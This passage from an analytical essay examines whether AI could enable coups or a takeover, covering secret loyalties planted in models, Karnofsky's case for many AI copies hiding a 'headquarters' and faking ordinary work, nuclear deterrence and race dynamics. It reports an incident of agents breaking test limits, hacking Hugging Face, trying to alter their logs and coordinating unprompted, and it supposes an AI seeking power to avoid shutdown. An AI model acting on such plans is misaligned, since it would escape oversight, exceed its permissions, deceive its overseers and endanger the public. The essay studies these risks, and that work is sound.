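| Production | Management, then physical work once robots are good enough | Building plants and obtaining materials and parts |
| Operation | Piloting, intelligence analysis, planning of supplies | Making the machines, maintaining and repairing them |
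| Obedience | The decision to carry out an order, wherever AI does the job | Getting AI into the armed forces |

Replacing the people who must obey orders may require the least new construction. A government that already had drones and computer networks could hand more of their operation to AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger, and each step would also remove someone who could refuse an order.

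### How a few people could seize a state

Hart noted that governments can force people to obey only if enough others support them willingly. He saw the danger of a strong state as "the oppression of numbers with whose support it can dispense". AI could greatly increase the number of people whose support a state doesn't need.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the person it served needed it. Armed forces might install such a model without knowing, and it could pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to build. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade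 officials and break into computer systems before anyone else had a comparable system.

A coup would not require an AI army as large as a human one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions, each with up to about a thousand soldiers, have been enough for past coups when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Automating a few important units might therefore be enough if everyone else expected the coup to succeed and stayed out of it.

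That proviso still leaves a large role for people. Officers outside the plot could cut off fuel and communications, and officials could refuse to carry out the new government's decisions. To last, a coup would eventually need AI to do much of the work of these officers and officials as well. In a country where AI ran little more than a few drone squadrons, the plotters would face much the same problem as those in Moscow.

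Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the strongest models. They also want military AI to obey the law and not just its commanders. An AI soldier that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal from every copy at once, while the Moscow plotters would have had to win over their officers one by one.

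A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have given it an ideal opportunity to take power itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, though a leader who faces prison after losing office may accept it.

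### Winning by numbers

Bostrom's account of an AI takeover relies on a system intelligent enough to outdo any human opponent at strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could also overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

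He estimated their number from the gap between the cost of training an AI system and the cost of running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could then run about 300 million copies for a year. This is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more chips to run more copies, until there were billions.

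The estimate depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If a human-level system took only 10^26 operations to train, roughly the upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies. Companies could deploy more than that, because they have far more chips than one such run uses. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is a better guide to the present. That is about three times the size of the American armed forces but a very small share of the world's workers. For now, Karnofsky's argument holds only if the number of AI systems grows rapidly or they coordinate much better than their opponents do.

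Hobbes argued that the number of people a group needs for safety depends on the enemy it faces, and that a huge crowd gains nothing from its size if everyone follows their own judgement. Such a crowd is easily "subdued by a very few that agree together". The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire partly supports this idea. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and took the capital two years later, but tens of thousands of the empire's local enemies fought on his side, and smallpox had killed much of the population.

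Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies too. AI systems exist only on servers, which people could switch off, so he thinks they would need a "headquarters", meaning property and computers beyond their opponents' reach. Allies could rent these in their own names, perhaps because they were paid or threatened. AI systems could also stay on a company's servers and fake ordinary work. A headquarters could expand quietly until attacking it became too dangerous, as attacking many small countries is today.

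A large secret headquarters would be hard to hide. A 5-megawatt site would attract less attention than a big data centre, but it could run only about 70,000 AI workers at about 70 watts each. Faking ordinary work inside existing data centres is more plausible, because the owners already pay for the power and chips there.

Karnofsky thinks running only a few AI systems would not remove the danger, because one that escaped would find plenty of chips to rent and few other AI systems competing for them. He expects some warning signs before an attack, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless fights until they suddenly see a chance to win together. He deliberately leaves aside why AI systems would want to attack, so his essay supports a claim about what they could do but not about how likely they are to do it.

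### Nuclear deterrence

A country with far better AI than its rivals would still have to deal with their nuclear weapons. A few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. If a state has 200 weapons and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, two survive on average, and the chance that none survive is only 13 per cent (0.99^200). To be 90 per cent sure of facing no retaliation, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent for each weapon.

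However, the weapons might not fail independently. A flaw in a shared communications network could disable many at once, and having many weapons would then offer much less protection. States guard against this by using several separate systems and giving some crews instructions to follow if they lose contact. An attacker could hardly test whether it had got past all these precautions without starting the war.

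Nuclear deterrence is a strong objection to the idea that a country could quickly conquer its rivals, but it is of little use against a coup. Nuclear weapons cannot protect a country from its own leaders, and whoever seized the state would take over its arsenal. Deterrence might also fail against an AI system that did not care how many people died. Such a system would still have reason to avoid a nuclear war while it depended on power stations and chip factories that people ran.

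### Defenders with their own AI

If several companies and governments have powerful AI, they may keep each other in check. The leading developers were only a few points apart on public tests in autumn 2026, so an attacker with a slight lead would face defenders with systems nearly as good.

Karnofsky accepts that this objection works against many stories about AI and military technology. But he thinks it fails if the AI systems have different aims from people and cooperate with one another, because the systems that people counted on for their defence would then join the other side. The main disagreement is over whether they would do so. Systems from competing companies have no obvious reason to share a goal, but secret loyalties and similar training methods could give many of them the same fault.

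How well defence works also depends on the kind of attack. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in digital fields such as cybersecurity, since AI can speed up both. Elsewhere, defence may take longer because it requires more physical work. A virus spreads by itself, for instance, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person. Even equal AI on both sides would not make up for that difference. In fields where defence has the advantage, better AI could make the world more stable.

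### Pre-emptive action by rivals

Rivals may act before they know how well their defences work. Hobbes listed distrust as one of the main causes of war, because someone who fears a stronger neighbour has a reason to strike first. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could prompt other states to take or threaten pre-emptive action. They might secretly interfere with a training run or, in the worst case, bomb a data centre, since a gigawatt site is easy to find.

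*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this danger to argue against a race to build superintelligence. The usual case for a race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, a country's rivals would have strong reason to go to war before that country won. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

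They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. These illustrative numbers show what a country might gain in each case:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when p is above 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth 3.8 instead of 3, p would have to be above 83 per cent. If it were worth more than 4, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

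The argument therefore depends on how dangerous winning the race would be. A leader confident of controlling its AI and surviving any attack would value racing alone more highly than Katzke and Futerman do. Rivals also have little trust in each other. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share America's planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

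Pre-emption also works only if rivals notice in time. A software-driven intelligence explosion could begin inside a company on chips it already owned. Bostrom warned that intelligence agencies might miss the signs or politicians might ignore them. The threat of an attack could make detection harder by giving the leading project a reason to hide its progress.

### From a design to a weapon in use

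A better design can take years to become a usable weapon. In 1940, an American company built the prototype of the Mustang fighter in about 100 days. British pilots first flew it in combat in May 1942, nearly two years after the prototype, although Britain was at war and wanted aircraft urgently. In peacetime this can take far longer. The United States chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready in 2015.

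AI could speed up design and production planning, and a government in a hurry could skip some approvals. But the government would still need prototypes, tests, factories, and either trained crews or reliable software to replace them. Building a new air force would therefore take longer than a three-month lead in AI, and during those months or years rivals could copy the technology or decide to attack.

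Attacks on computer systems and better planning for existing forces do not have this delay. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest military lead could become decisive. Persuading important decision-makers would not need a factory either. If an AI lead gave anyone a sudden military advantage, it would therefore most likely be over computer networks and the weapons connected to them.

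### The American nuclear monopoly

A group with a decisive advantage, enough to dominate the world, might choose not to use it. Bostrom gives several reasons in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. More power might do little to get them what they want, they might follow rules that forbid taking it, they might be unsure of the outcome, they might not trust each other, or the drawbacks of trying might be too great. If they did use their advantage, they could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

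His comparison is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It could have tried to keep its monopoly by threatening or attacking any country that began to build them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured some version of this. Instead, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. The plan would also have prevented any great power from vetoing punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb three years later.

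The United States may not have had a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, so this case does not clearly show a country with such an advantage choosing restraint. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and many of its factories in the Second World War and still won, so destroying a few cities might not have made it surrender.

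America also lacked the soldiers to occupy it. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.6 million in 1947, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated to demand to go home sooner. Although America was the only country with atomic bombs, it could not simply order its army to stay. AI might remove this dependence on human cooperation.

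Officials and experts often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the analogy imperfect but partly useful. An important difference is that AI might be able to run an occupied country as well as help to conquer it, while atomic bombs could destroy cities but not govern them.

The case also provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up an advantage for everyone's safety. Carl Shulman (2011) writes that scientists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to choose between giving up the bomb and accepting a serious risk of extinction. A more formal study came only after the first tests.

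### Whether the same restraints would hold an AI back

Extra territory or money usually matters less to people who already have plenty. Bostrom remarks that a state will not normally risk all its land for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. A state that valued land by the square root of its area would need a chance above about 32 per cent (1/√10) for the gamble to be worthwhile. An AI that valued every unit equally would accept any chance above 10 per cent, so it would be much more willing to gamble on taking over the world.

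An AI need not have goals of this kind, and Bostrom says only that it might. Developers could try to train systems that want only a limited amount of something. However, modest goals do not guarantee peaceful behaviour. Hobbes thought that even people content with little would have to expand, because their neighbours would otherwise grow stronger. An AI with a small task might similarly seek power so that no one could switch it off before it finished.

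People often refuse to do certain things however much they would gain, or stop once a result is good enough. Harry Truman, president during the American nuclear monopoly, told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb killed women and children and that they could not treat it as an ordinary weapon. He kept to that rule in those years, though his successors might have thought differently.

AI companies also try to teach their systems rules, so whether those rules would work is a bigger worry than Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might have none. There is already evidence that they can fail. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. The agents gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. They were trying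 to complete the test, not to gain power.

**Uncertainty.** Revolutions often turn out badly for the people who start them, which makes others cautious about drastic steps they can't undo. American leaders in the late 1940s did not know whether an attack on the Soviet Union would work, and many believed they had time. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but they tested one the following month.

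A superintelligence might judge its chances better than people could. That would not always make it more aggressive, since it might see more clearly that an attack would fail. It might also know little about rivals' secret AI systems, and such uncertainty can encourage action as well as caution. A leader who feared that rivals would catch up within three months would have less time than Truman did to wait for better information.

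An attack on the Soviet Union would have killed enormous numbers of people and might have started a long war in Europe. Bostrom argues that a large enough technological lead would reduce such harms. If a country could disarm all others without hurting anyone, or persuade their citizens to support a world government, it would be far more tempted to try. Many people might welcome the result if the new government were fair.

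An AI would have reason to avoid human deaths only if it cared about people or needed them. At first it probably would need them. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it developed something better. During that period, killing the people who kept the electricity on would be self-defeating. This reason for restraint would disappear once robots could maintain the power stations, chip factories and mines.

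**Coordination.** People who plan to seize power together have to worry that, once they win, a smaller group among them could exclude the rest. A bloc of countries that has outgrown its rivals could split in the same way. Members who foresee such a split have good reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom thinks an AI system that was a single unified agent would not have this problem.

Present AI systems are not unified in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a company's many copies of a model amount to a small civilisation, but they do not all work in harmony. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a large team of agents did worse than several small ones, even though its members shared a goal. Agents like these would have trouble organising a company, and a secret campaign against every government would be harder still.

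Hobbes wrote that bees and ants cooperate by nature, while people need agreements and a government to enforce them. Different instructions can give two copies of one AI model opposing aims, even though the copies might seem closer to ants because they have the same training and no children or careers to compete for. Each copy also sees only its own conversation or task, and it cannot tell from its training what the others are doing or whether a message from another copy is genuine.

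The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can sometimes overcome their poor coordination. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated, unprompted, through a makeshift message board, having begun with no organisation. One incident does not outweigh the experiments, which measured how well teams worked under controlled conditions. But it does make poor coordination a weak safeguard, particularly since a takeover attempt might need only a few hundred agents to work together well.

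Better coordination also has commercial value. Companies already run groups of agents in parallel when they want the best performance, and a company whose agents can share a large project without duplicating work will earn more from them. AI developers have a stronger reason to remove this restraint than any other on Bostrom's list.
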